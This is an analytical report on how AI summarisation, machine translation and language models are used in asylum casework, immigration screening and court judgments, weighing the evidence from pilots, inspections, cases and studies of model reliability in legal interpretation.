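The Home Office's central defence is that the tools do not decide claims, and that a caseworker must read all the evidence before granting or refusing one. If everyone follows that rule, a bad summary should be little more than an annoyance. The caseworker would, for example, reach a threat on page 31 of the transcript and notice that the summary omits it.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, respond that nothing requires caseworkers to verify the model's text against its source. This is consistent with the department's position, because someone can read every page of a transcript, as the rule demands, without comparing it with the summary line by line. Whether they notice a discrepancy then depends on their memory and the order in which they read. A caseworker who reads the summary first will start the transcript with a story already in mind,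 and may treat the threat as a detail because the summary presented it that way. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, made a simpler version of this point to Context in 2025, warning of a human making the decision based on inaccurate information.

The department also relies on its quality checks, which include a monthly check on whether caseworkers considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. Norris cited this check as a safeguard in June 2026, but Turley later confirmed that assessors do not examine the AI summary as part of it. Assessors can see whether a decision letter deals with a medical report, but they can hardly tell whether the caseworker read the report itself or only a summary, unless the letter contains an error that reading the report would have prevented.

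The remaining part of the defence is training. According to Norris, everyone in the department had to complete a general course called "AI for all" in 2025, and caseworkers were trained comprehensively on the search tool before its launch. There was no standard operating procedure for using the tool. Alsherif and Deen call the general course generic and object that the minister gave no detail of its content or length. Open Rights Group found conflicting accounts of the training in different official replies. Given how trained physicians fared with flawed suggestions from the same model, better courses would probably help only a little.

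### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers say that the summary tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth objects that caseworkers save this time by spending less time on the transcript. The pilot figures allow a rough test of that objection.

The tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of the comparison group's time, so caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without it and about 49 with it. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a 50-page transcript with 250 words a page would take 52 minutes to read, and many transcripts are shorter. Caseworkers using the tool therefore had about enough time to read a whole transcript once, while those without it also had time to reread parts.

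These numbers are consistent with both of the ministers' claims. The tool may mostly save caseworkers from reviewing a claim a second time, which fits their comments to the evaluators that the summary worked as a refresher. Inspectors also found that 73% of the caseworkers they surveyed always or often worked on an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview then decides the claim, having already heard the claimant's account.

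After reading the transcript, a caseworker may go back to it to check whether the applicant said March or May, or whether the threat came before the strike. If the caseworker checks the summary instead, an error in it affects the details that the applicant's credibility depends on.

Savings also varied between people. Some interviewees said they saved hardly any time, because without references they still had to search the transcript. Others must have saved more than the 23-minute average. If a third of the group saved nothing, the rest would have saved about 35 minutes each and spent 37 on the transcript, which for 50 pages is closer to skimming than reading. The pilot did not record who read what, so this is only a possibility.

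Workload pressure makes this more likely. In the inspectors' survey, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that their targets were set at the right level, and only about a quarter said they regularly met them. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025. A caseworker who is behind can spend the spare 23 minutes on a harder question or on starting the next case, and 84% of those surveyed believed that senior managers put quantity first.

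There is little sign so far that the tools have sped up the system as a whole. Electronic Immigration Network reports Open Rights Group's calculation that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. This does not show that the summary tool slowed decisions, because the queue of undecided claims had shrunk and the department may have changed its staffing or priorities. But claims typically wait weeks or months between steps, and saving 23 minutes of a caseworker's day was unlikely to shorten those waits much.

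### The standard of decisions without the summary tool

A fair assessment of the tools has to allow for the poor quality of existing decisions. The chief inspector's June 2026 report covers the year before the summary tool went live. Of the 3,040 decisions sampled, 54% were rated satisfactory, meaning they had minor errors at most. Another 23% contained a significant error, and 18% contained a "fail" error although the assessor thought the outcome was probably correct.

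The last 6% of decisions have a fail error and either a probably wrong outcome or an error that concerns safeguarding, security or modern slavery, whatever the outcome. These decisions are usually described as wrong, but the share of wrong outcomes in the sample may be somewhat below 6%. A Home Office unit also reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a tribunal, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed.

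The model does not replace the caseworker, so its errors add to the caseworker's own unless the time it saves goes into better decisions. Comparing the 22% of summaries that failed with the 46% of decisions that were unsatisfactory therefore doesn't show that the model is more accurate. A summary should be compared with whatever the caseworker used before, such as notes and a memory of the interview, but nobody has measured how often those are wrong. Decision quality can also change without AI. Between July 2019 and December 2020, with no time limit on interviews and no AI model, caseworkers met the target of 75% satisfactory decisions in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others.

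The inspection's findings also complicate the case for simply withdrawing the tools. Some caseworkers had already used Copilot and ChatGPT for work where the department forbids it. Managers partly blamed poor awareness of the approved search tool on timing, because the department had introduced Copilot at about the same time for tasks outside caseworkers' main work. When caseworkers use an unapproved chatbot, they write their prompts privately, and no specialist samples the results. If the Home Office suspended its own tools, some of its overworked staff would probably turn to unapproved ones. This is a reason to police the unapproved tools, but it does not show that the approved ones are safe.

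### Outside scrutiny

Claimants can't act as a check on the summaries because, as Turley wrote in August 2026, they "are not specifically told AI has been used". Lawyers and researchers have little more information. The prosecution service, the courts service and the schools inspectorate have entered their summarising tools in the government's public register of algorithms, but the Home Office has only one entry, for a visitor visa system. It says it is completing the missing records retrospectively.

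The evaluation says the department completed equality assessments for both tools, but it has not published them. *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), an April answer from another Home Office minister, left open whether the department would publish the data protection assessments. By October, it had released these only in redacted form. The department also confirmed that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, guidance issued in February 2025, and noted that the tools began as pilots. Alsherif and Deen point out that the guidance came out before either tool went into full use. A legal opinion for Open Rights Group treats this as one reason the tools are probably unlawful.

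The 2025 evaluation recommended that the Home Office fix the known limitations before a full rollout, monitor the tools continuously in their early stages, and evaluate them fully after deployment. The sampling of summaries is a start on the monitoring. The department told its critics that it planned no independent audit because the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". That is an odd reason, since every asylum caseworker already has the tools and an early audit would leave time to act on its findings.

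The chief inspector has access that outsiders lack, but his fieldwork ended in December 2025, four months before the summary tool went live. His report has only one paragraph on AI. As of 12 October 2026, nobody had independently inspected the tools. Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office to request an independent inspection, and Alsherif and Deen want the expert group that advises the inspectorate on country information to examine the search tool's summaries as well.

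## Machine translation and text screening in immigration work

Both British asylum tools work on text that is already in English. In much other immigration work, software first has to translate what a person said or wrote, and the official may read only the translation.

### Where translation software comes in

Advice groups told researchers for a Verfassungsblog article on Austria that border guards there and Frontex, the EU's border agency, use translation apps to talk to people they have just stopped. The American border agency has its own app, CBP Translate, which uses Google's cloud translation service, according to *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications*. EU law entitles asylum seekers to a human interpreter at their personal interview but leaves automated translation unregulated in much of the rest of the procedure.

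Errors can also enter through written forms. Many people applying for asylum in the United States fill in the English form without a lawyer. Until recently, they could explain mistakes in the form at an interview. Common Dreams' *New Trump Asylum Rule Would Send Hundreds of Thousands of Applicants Straight* describes a 2026 rule that lets the immigration service skip the interview and refer a case to an immigration judge on the documents alone. The government estimated that the rule could affect up to 444,724 pending cases and about 132,000 new applicants a year. Immigration judges also have wider powers to dismiss, without a full hearing, claims they consider legally deficient, so a badly translated form could end a claim before anyone has listened to the applicant.

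Applicants also submit letters from witnesses and papers from foreign courts, which their families often translate as cheaply as they can. The government finds and translates social media posts itself. The author may never learn which post an official read or how it was translated into English.

### Why small differences count

An asylum seeker usually tells the same story several times, and officials compare the versions because they have little else to check. The Independent reports that in November 2023 the Home Office refused asylum to two Honduran sisters who said a gang was hunting them, because their accounts were "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence". In another British case, which reached the Upper Tribunal, a judge gave very little weight to an appellant's evasive manner, but counted against him an explanation for claiming asylum late that did not fit the rest of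 his story.

Comparing accounts makes some sense because people who invent a story do lose track of it, but a mistranslation produces the same kind of contradiction as a lie. Suppose a woman gives four accounts with 20 checkable details in each, and the translations get 99% of the details right. The chance that all 80 are translated correctly is about 45%, so more than half of honest applicants in her position would have at least one false discrepancy on file.

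This assumes that errors are random. If one tool made the same mistake in all four accounts, the accounts would agree and nobody would notice the error. Using an interpreter for the interview and an app for the form is therefore particularly likely to create contradictions.

Even when software translates an asylum seeker's answer correctly, an official could record the wrong ground for the claim. Refugee law protects people persecuted for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, so American officials ask about each. The Regulatory Review's *Lost in Translation in Immigration Detention* (2021) describes a detained woman who, when asked about her race, answered, "Yes, we are Indigenous. We are Hondurans." She may pass the first screening if the official records that she was persecuted for being Indigenous, but not if the official records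 that she was persecuted for being Honduran.

### Three well-known American examples

The most often repeated case comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, was helping a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US court had rejected. The woman had said in her interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail found in the documents that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

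The story is plausible and shows how a small error can damage a claim, but it rests on one translator's account, which doesn't include the name of the court or the tool. Later versions can make this one case look like several. The Lowy Institute commentary repeats it without new evidence. *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications* says the pronoun change happens "sometimes" and gives a different reason for the refusals, which is that officials thought several people had filed one application.

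In the second case, a woman fleeing domestic violence said in Spanish that "mi jefe" had abused her. The phrase literally means "my boss", but many speakers use it for their father. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, the phrase was translated as "my boss", officials at first denied her asylum, and she won after human translators stepped in. The error is material because a person can usually escape a boss by leaving the job. Futurism's *Language Barrier* retells the case from the Guardian, whose source was Respond's founder, Ariel Koren.

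The third example is a figure of 40%, which two outlets reported differently. Context relayed an estimate that 40% of one translator's Afghan cases had machine translation problems. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen of the same network said that if "we rely on machines", he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be incorrect. The first is a rough recollection of past cases and the second is a prediction about decisions, so neither is a count. People also tend to call in a crisis translator after something has gone wrong, so even a careful count of such cases would overestimate how common the problem is.

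Much of this evidence comes from a single organisation, which provides human translators and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. Its staff know the languages and see the files, so their examples deserve attention. The most useful may be Yaseen's observation that the tools he tried could not translate some Dari words for relatives or some military ranks. A former soldier who fought alongside the Americans may need his rank to prove his claim.

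### Google Translate and refugees' posts

In 2019 ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* revealed an internal manual of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides many immigration applications. In it, USCIS told officers that the "most efficient approach" to refugees' foreign-language social media posts was to use a free online translation service, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate.

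The manual covered only people joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status, about 3% of the refugees admitted in 2017. USCIS would not tell ProPublica whether officers used the same procedure for others. It had said it would not refuse refugees on the basis of social media alone. But its draft review of a screening pilot had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and another review found that two cases needed a native Arabic speaker. Under the manual, officers could ask for an expert translator when a post used dialect or slang, but an officer who can't read the language would have trouble recognizing either.

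ProPublica asked language professors to test the service on a few casual tweets. An Urdu writer's remark that he had received many spankings and much love from his parents became "The beating is too big and the love is too windy," which is too garbled for anyone to rely on. In a Persian joke about Iranian officials with relatives in the West, "Whose child lives in America?" became "When will you taste America?", above a picture of Iranian elites with their hands raised. This error is more worrying because an officer looking for threats might well flag the tweet.

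### The languages today

Those examples are seven years old, and machine translation has improved greatly since then. The 2026 tests by Bansal and colleagues included Persian, but they used sentences about the pandemic, which differ from the way people write to their friends.

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a test of Microsoft's translation service at an emergency call centre in Ohio, which had begun using it to accept text messages in 55 languages. They visited in September 2025, and two colleagues tried the service with phrases from real messages. For Arabic, it was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use for texting. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari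 keyboard.

This short trial by two people yields no error rate, but it shows how a tool can nominally support a language and still fail many of its speakers. The same spellings and dialects are common in the posts that immigration officers read. To measure an error rate for Pashto or Dari, an agency would need to test its tool on statements and posts like those in its own files.

### A letter translated by ChatGPT

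*AA v SSHD*, which the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026, concerned an Egyptian asylum claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood and was considered one of its "distinguished members". In Lee's account, YR first told the judge that his daughter had translated the letter. The judge then noticed that it ended with an offer, typical of chatbot output, to turn the text into a formal affidavit or give it "more neutral wording". YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

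The judge thought it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had to discover this. But the Home Office's representative did not argue that the translation reduced the letter's weight, given that a person had been involved. The case therefore doesn't settle how much weight a machine-translated letter should get when someone objects.

The Home Office did argue that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his role. A translation can create such a gap. If YR had written "well known" and the model had translated it as "distinguished", the witness would appear to exaggerate. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the daughter's comparison was the right check, though she was hardly independent. A tribunal could settle the point cheaply by having an interpreter read the Arabic original aloud. In an earlier appeal about the Brotherhood,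 which went on to the Upper Tribunal, the judge noted that no translator had confirmed the accuracy of the documents.

### Screening visa holders' posts

American officials now look at far more accounts than in fiscal 2018, when USCIS carried out 11,740 social media screenings. Since 30 March 2026, many more kinds of visa applicants have had to list five years of account names and make their profiles public, according to National Law Review's *DOS and USCIS Expand Immigration Screening Across Visas and Benefits* (2026). The State Department was reportedly extending this to journalists, but declined to confirm it (Lewis, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, 2026). Neither article mentions AI.

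Legit.ng's *List of social media posts that can lead to deportation in US* describes how the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme uses AI to help review tens of thousands of visa holders' accounts for political activity that officials consider harmful to US foreign policy. The article doesn't name the software. A keyword filter, a trained classifier and a language model would make quite different mistakes, so outsiders can't say much about how reliable the reviews are.

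The volume of posts alone is a reason for concern. If 50,000 people had 400 posts each and the software wrongly flagged one post in 10,000, it would flag 2,000 harmless posts. The number of people who lost visas as a result would depend on who reads the flagged posts, and whether that person knows the language and can recognize a joke. Revocations have also followed arrests and convictions, so a revoked visa alone doesn't show that a post was misread.

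### The immunologist who wired control panels

In February 2026, Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026) writes in an advice column that the refusal letter cited a mismatch between her duties and the work experience she claimed, but the duties it described were not hers. They included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, according to a Toronto Star report quoted by Slashdot (2026).

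The letter also included a disclaimer that generative AI had supported the processing and that an officer had verified everything it produced. The Star believed this was the first Canadian refusal letter to include such a disclaimer. Anyone who compared the duties with Adé's job title would have seen the problem, so the officer's check either did not happen or was very superficial. The source of the error is less clear, because the duties read like an electrician's and could have come from a standard job description or someone else's file rather than being invented by the model.

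Canada's immigration department told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*). It also confirmed to Alota, in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*, that it uses AI to sort applications and generate "officer summaries". The two statements are compatible if writing a summary doesn't count as deciding, but Adé's refusal shows that this distinction can give an applicant little protection. Canadian officers also use Chinook, an older tool that helps them organise files and prepare reasons (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*), but complaints about it are not evidence about language models.

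Not every fabricated quotation comes from AI. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports on *Horvath v. Canada*, in which a refugee board had stripped a Hungarian man of his status. On the main question, whether criminal harassment is a serious crime, the board quoted a Federal Court statement that appears in none of that court's decisions. The judge sent the case back in November 2026. Although the quotation resembles a typical AI error, nobody raised AI in court, the board tells its members not to use it, and the man's own lawyer attributes the quotation to carelessness.

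### Austria, Germany and the Netherlands

In reply to an information request from researchers writing for Verfassungsblog, Austria's Interior Ministry confirmed that its asylum authority uses Perplexity, You.com, Copilot and PDF GPT to research countries of origin. Staff also use these tools to draft translations and edit documents. The authority uses the translation service DeepL for country information and is testing a chatbot that will search its own country database. An error in a country report can affect every applicant from that country.

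German officials use dialect recognition software to help determine where a person comes from, and the Dutch immigration service is turning to AI for language analysis. Such a system can misidentify an applicant's region of origin, which may well cause a claim to fail, but it misclassifies the person's speech rather than changing what they said.

The table sorts these uses by the kind of software involved.

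| Use | Software | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan woman's statement, 2020 | Unnamed translation tool | Almost certainly not, given the date |
| "Mi jefe" statement | Unnamed | Unknown |
| Vetting of refugees' posts, 2019 | Google Translate and similar services | No |
| Letter in *AA v SSHD* | ChatGPT | Yes |
| Catch and Revoke | Unnamed | Unknown |
| Refusal of Kémy Adé | Unnamed generative AI | Probably |
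| Austrian country research | Perplexity, Copilot and others | Yes |
| Austrian translation of country information | DeepL | No, a dedicated translator |
| German dialect recognition | Specialised speech software | No |
| Dutch language analysis | Unnamed | Probably not |

The best-known translation errors come from older or unidentified software. They are good evidence of how officials react to a mistranslation, but not of how often a current model would make one.

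### Letting the model choose

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) tested how AI models would select immigrants. They repeated an earlier experiment in which people played US immigration officials and chose between two invented applicants, but had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the choice. Each profile listed nine facts, including education, English, job plans and reason for coming. Each model judged 10,000 random pairs and could answer only "Case 1" or "Case 2".

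Mao and Zhao then estimated a weight β for each fact. If two applicants differ in only one fact, the chance that the model chooses the applicant whose fact has weight β over the one with the comparison value is 1/(1 + e^−β). For a job contract, GPT-4's β was 4.39, which gives a 99% chance of choosing the applicant with the contract. The table converts some of the published weights the same way.

| Applicant, compared with an otherwise identical one | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
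|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job contract, not just plans to look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Used an interpreter, not fluent in English | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Fleeing persecution, not joining family | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| From Iraq, not India | 35% | 48% | 59% |

Mao and Zhao conclude that the models' strategies align with people's. The models often favor the same traits as people do, but their preferences are much more extreme, partly because a single model is more consistent than a crowd of people. GPT-4 also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the country without permission, which would be a disastrous rule for refugees. The models did better on nationality than people, who rated Iraqis lower.

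The researchers also asked the models to explain their choices, but the explanations were a poor guide to them. GPT-4 suggested extra security checks for Iraqis, yet slightly favoured them in its choices. GPT-3.5 described using an interpreter as a sign of respect for the process, but it chose fluent speakers over applicants who needed one nearly nine times out of ten.

Both models are now old, and the task was general immigration, where no answer is correct, rather than asylum. The profiles were short and in clear English, so the experiment measured preferences rather than misreading. In a real system the two problems would combine, since a model that strongly prefers certain jobs would apply that preference to a mistranslated job title.

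### Compared with a human interpreter

People mistranslate too, sometimes with terrible results. In 2011, an interpreter on an emergency call in Portland, Oregon, turned "2601 111th Avenue" into "2600 101st Avenue". The ambulance went to the wrong address, and the woman who needed it died three days later. The Tamil interpreter in the Australian asylum case also made mistakes.

The available error rates allow only a partial comparison between software and human interpreters. In the English-to-Russian test by Popov and colleagues, two machine systems were slightly more accurate than the human translation. Software can therefore match a professional on written text in a widely spoken language, but this is little evidence of how well it would translate the speech of a frightened person speaking Pashto. A useful comparison would have interpreters and software translate the same recorded asylum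 interviews, and the same linguists mark both. No agency appears to have published one.

Without machine translation, people often still have no professional interpreter. Since September 2023, many people seeking asylum in the United States have had to bring their own interpreter to the interview. In Fronteras Desk's *Asylum seekers must now provide their own interpreters. Advocates say that's impossible*, Koren calls this nearly impossible for those in detention. Even where interpreters are free, people may not get one. The Ohio call centre used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%, although 6.4% of residents over five speak English less than very well. Many of those residents can presumably manage a short call in English, but the gap is large.

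Court and colleagues object to comparing machine translation with no help at all, because American law already requires emergency services to provide language access. Their objection is right for a government agency, which can hire telephone interpreters and shouldn't get credit for replacing them with something worse. It is less convincing for a family translating a witness letter at home. An app may be the best they can afford, and it does much less harm if a judge who finds a discrepancy knows that an app produced the English.

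## Language models in judgments and legal interpretation

A judge who knows that an app translated a witness's letter can allow for translation errors. Judges also use models to generate text, and the parties may not know when they do.

Judges mainly use language models to summarise the evidence and arguments in a case, draft part of a judgment, or explain what a word in a law or contract ordinarily means. A judge can check a summary against the case file, and a draft against the file, the law and their own conclusions. They often have nothing to check an ordinary meaning against, because it depends on how people in general would understand the word. The invented cases that some lawyers cite get most of the publicity, but they are fabrications rather than misreadings.

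### Summaries and drafts

British immigration judges may have Copilot outline a case, build a timeline and list the disputed issues, but they may not use it for analysis. Christopher McNall, a judge in another tribunal, wrote in his published decision in the 2025 tax case *VP Evans v HMRC* that Copilot had summarised the documents for him, that he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and that he had not used it for legal research. He explained that the case suited the tool because it was a procedural dispute he could decide without a hearing. An asylum appeal that depends on credibility is much less suitable.

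Errors in drafting have been more public. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. His opinion attributed quotations to earlier judgments that do not contain them and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that do not appear in the law.

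The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for an explanation, that an intern had used ChatGPT in the New Jersey case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the Mississippi one. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Misreporting a real case or statute is a semantic error, and these errors were fairly easy to catch because the other side had lawyers and the texts were public. Far fewer people can notice when a draft misreports what a claimant said in a closed hearing.

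Appeal courts have begun to comment on trial judges' use of AI. LegalTech Monitor's *In opinion footnote 5th Circuit calls out trial judges AI use* (2026) quotes Judge Edith Jones, who wrote, in Grassley's words, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

In October 2025, an appeal chamber in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Judge Carlos Richeri, in the province of Chubut, had sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison, and his judgment still contained a chatbot's remark that one section was ready to copy and paste. The chamber objected that nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. It did not need to find that the model had got any fact wrong.

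Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in 2024. A judge had asked ChatGPT questions in a case about an autistic child's medical fees and included the answers in his judgment. The court let the ruling stand because he had reached his decision before consulting the model. Both courts asked who had decided the case, so neither approach would catch a judge who decides personally and in good faith, but based on a faulty summary.

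In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a trooper in Kansas used Google Translate to ask for consent to a search, and the outcome depended on a misreading. The court also held that an officer could not reasonably rely on the software for consent when better translation was available.

### Judge Newsom's argument

The third use became well known in May 2024 through *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a case in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, a child was injured on it, and his insurance covered only "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means and whether the trampoline counted. ChatGPT's answer was yes. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answer did not affect the outcome, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion to recommend the method.

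Newsom returned to it that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier. The robber's sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier, whom he had not touched. Newsom put the question to three models ten times each. The answers varied a little in wording and length, but he found that they agreed on the substance.

Newsom starts from a rule that many American judges accept, that a court should give a word the meaning ordinary people would unless the word is technical. He treats this meaning as a fact about how people use language. He argues that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous body of text, which runs from Hemingway to gossip magazines and comment threads. He adds that judges who quote a dictionary seldom explain why they picked that definition, and that courts have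 neither the time nor the money for surveys. A judge who asks a model can publish both the question and the answer. Newsom concludes that courts could use models alongside dictionaries and other aids.

The rule about ordinary meaning belongs to legal theory, and experiments can't settle it. The claim about training text is largely true, although Newsom conceded that such text leaves out much of what people say offline. The argument is weakest in its unstated assumption that a model's answer about a word reflects how people have used it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, doubt this. The training text also contains dictionaries, textbooks and forum arguments about language, and a model asked about meaning probably imitates those. A judge who uses a model to supplement dictionaries may therefore get a paraphrase of them.

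However a model produces its answers, they could still be useful if they stayed the same when the question was reworded and matched what ordinary people say.

### Nine ways to ask about a car accessory

Purushothama and colleagues tested both conditions on 138 short insurance scenarios. In one, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation unit in Steve's car, and the question is whether the unit is an "accessory" under his policy. Earlier researchers had asked more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States about the scenarios, collecting about 30 answers per scenario.

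In the new study, researchers put every scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, for a total of 18,630 questions. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. All except GPT-4 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately included several models trained only to predict text, because Newsom's argument relies on the quantity of training text. For each question, they recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", or with the letter of an option.

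The table shows which wordings the inconsistencies came from. A minority answer is one that differs from most of the model's answers to the same scenario. If all nine wordings produced minority answers equally often, each would account for about 11% of them.

| Wording | Share of all minority answers |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 3% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 5% |
| Is he not covered? | 8% |
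| Do you agree that he is covered? | 8% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 17% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 21% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 15% |
| Option A covered, option B not covered | 14% |
| Option A not covered, option B covered | 8% |

Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios in the simplest wording, so they were evidently not responding to the facts. Across the nine wordings, models gave both answers in 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs.

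Counting only unanimous answers makes GPT-4 look less consistent than it was. All nine of its answers agreed in only five scenarios, but at least seven agreed in another 120. Of its 1,242 answers, 220 (18%) differed from its majority answer for the same scenario. Few judges would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that a man is not covered, and people find such questions confusing too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models' answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

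The wording could also shift answers in a predictable direction. When the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed that the person was *not* covered, instead of whether he was, the share of verdicts in favour of coverage changed by more than 40 percentage points. A lawyer could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues similarly got the opposite answer by making small edits to the questions from *Snell* and *Deleon*.

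GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the simplest wording, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people said "covered" (R² = 0.60). With the best cut-off between yes and no, it predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates its accuracy because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off.

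In one case, GPT-4 appears to have simply misread an insurance policy. The policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. An artist filled her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", which describe a bathtub, but most people presumably noticed that the policy covered water, not paint. A model summarising an asylum rule could make the same mistake if it addressed the condition mentioned in the question but missed another condition in the same rule.

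### Newer models and a fairer comparison

Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, tested whether models' answers stay stable when a question is reworded. He took five contract disputes from an article that favoured using models and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The models' answers varied considerably from one paraphrase to another. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed more than the style, so part of the variation may have been justified.

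Choi also compared GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The models' answers differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is much more favourable to using models in court, reanalysed Choi's data and found that a typical individual's answers differed from that average by 21 to 23 points, about as much as the models' did.

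Whether that is good enough depends on what the judge would do instead. A judge who relies on intuition is also just one person, and not a randomly chosen one. A survey is much more accurate than either. If individuals typically miss by 22 points and their errors are independent, the average of 25 people would miss by only four or five points.

*Generative Gap Filling* also found that models agree with each other much more than people do. That agreement makes the method more repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the models are right, because developers train them on similar text. It can also hide real disagreement among people: if the public is evenly split on what a word means and three models all give the same answer, the judge will think the meaning is clear.

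Martínez (2025) supports the optimists more directly, using questions from decided American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that a model can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept similar figures but think judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no sign of when. Both positions are reasonable. A judge can treat the answer as one more opinion with little risk, but these results don't justify treating it as a measurement of public usage.

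Asking a model for a single answer may be a mistake. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard is a "vehicle", to see how its answers varied. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o answer as 2,835 people with realistic backgrounds, one for each participant in a 2020 survey on the same word, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. This is the most encouraging result so far, but it concerns one word, and "vehicles in the park" is probably the most discussed example in the philosophy of law. A more important test would use a word nobody has surveyed or written about, because that is when a court would most need help.

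Rewording a question is less of a problem for the newest models. Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the nine-wordings test on GPT-5 and found the model fairly stable when it reasoned step by step, though its answers still matched people's poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the leading commercial models, which are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no. Errors are harder to catch when a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, because rewording the question no longer reveals them.

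Judges have also asked models factual questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT in Discussing Whether "Common Knowledge" Inference* (2025) covers the appeal of a woman convicted of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car on a 98-degree day with the windows cracked open. Nobody had proved how hot the car became. The majority reversed the conviction, but a dissenting judge consulted ChatGPT on whether the danger was common knowledge. A model's answer to such a question is closer to unsworn expert evidence than to legal interpretation, and the defendant cannot cross-examine the model.

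### Models in the judge's chair

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, as law students had been, and none of the changes to the prompt made it behave more like a judge.

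GPT-4o evidently interpreted the precedents correctly, since it followed them. Its legal method differed from the judges', and people can disagree about which method is better. A defendant would prefer GPT-4o if the law were on his side, but not if he needed a judge to notice that a rule produces a cruel result.

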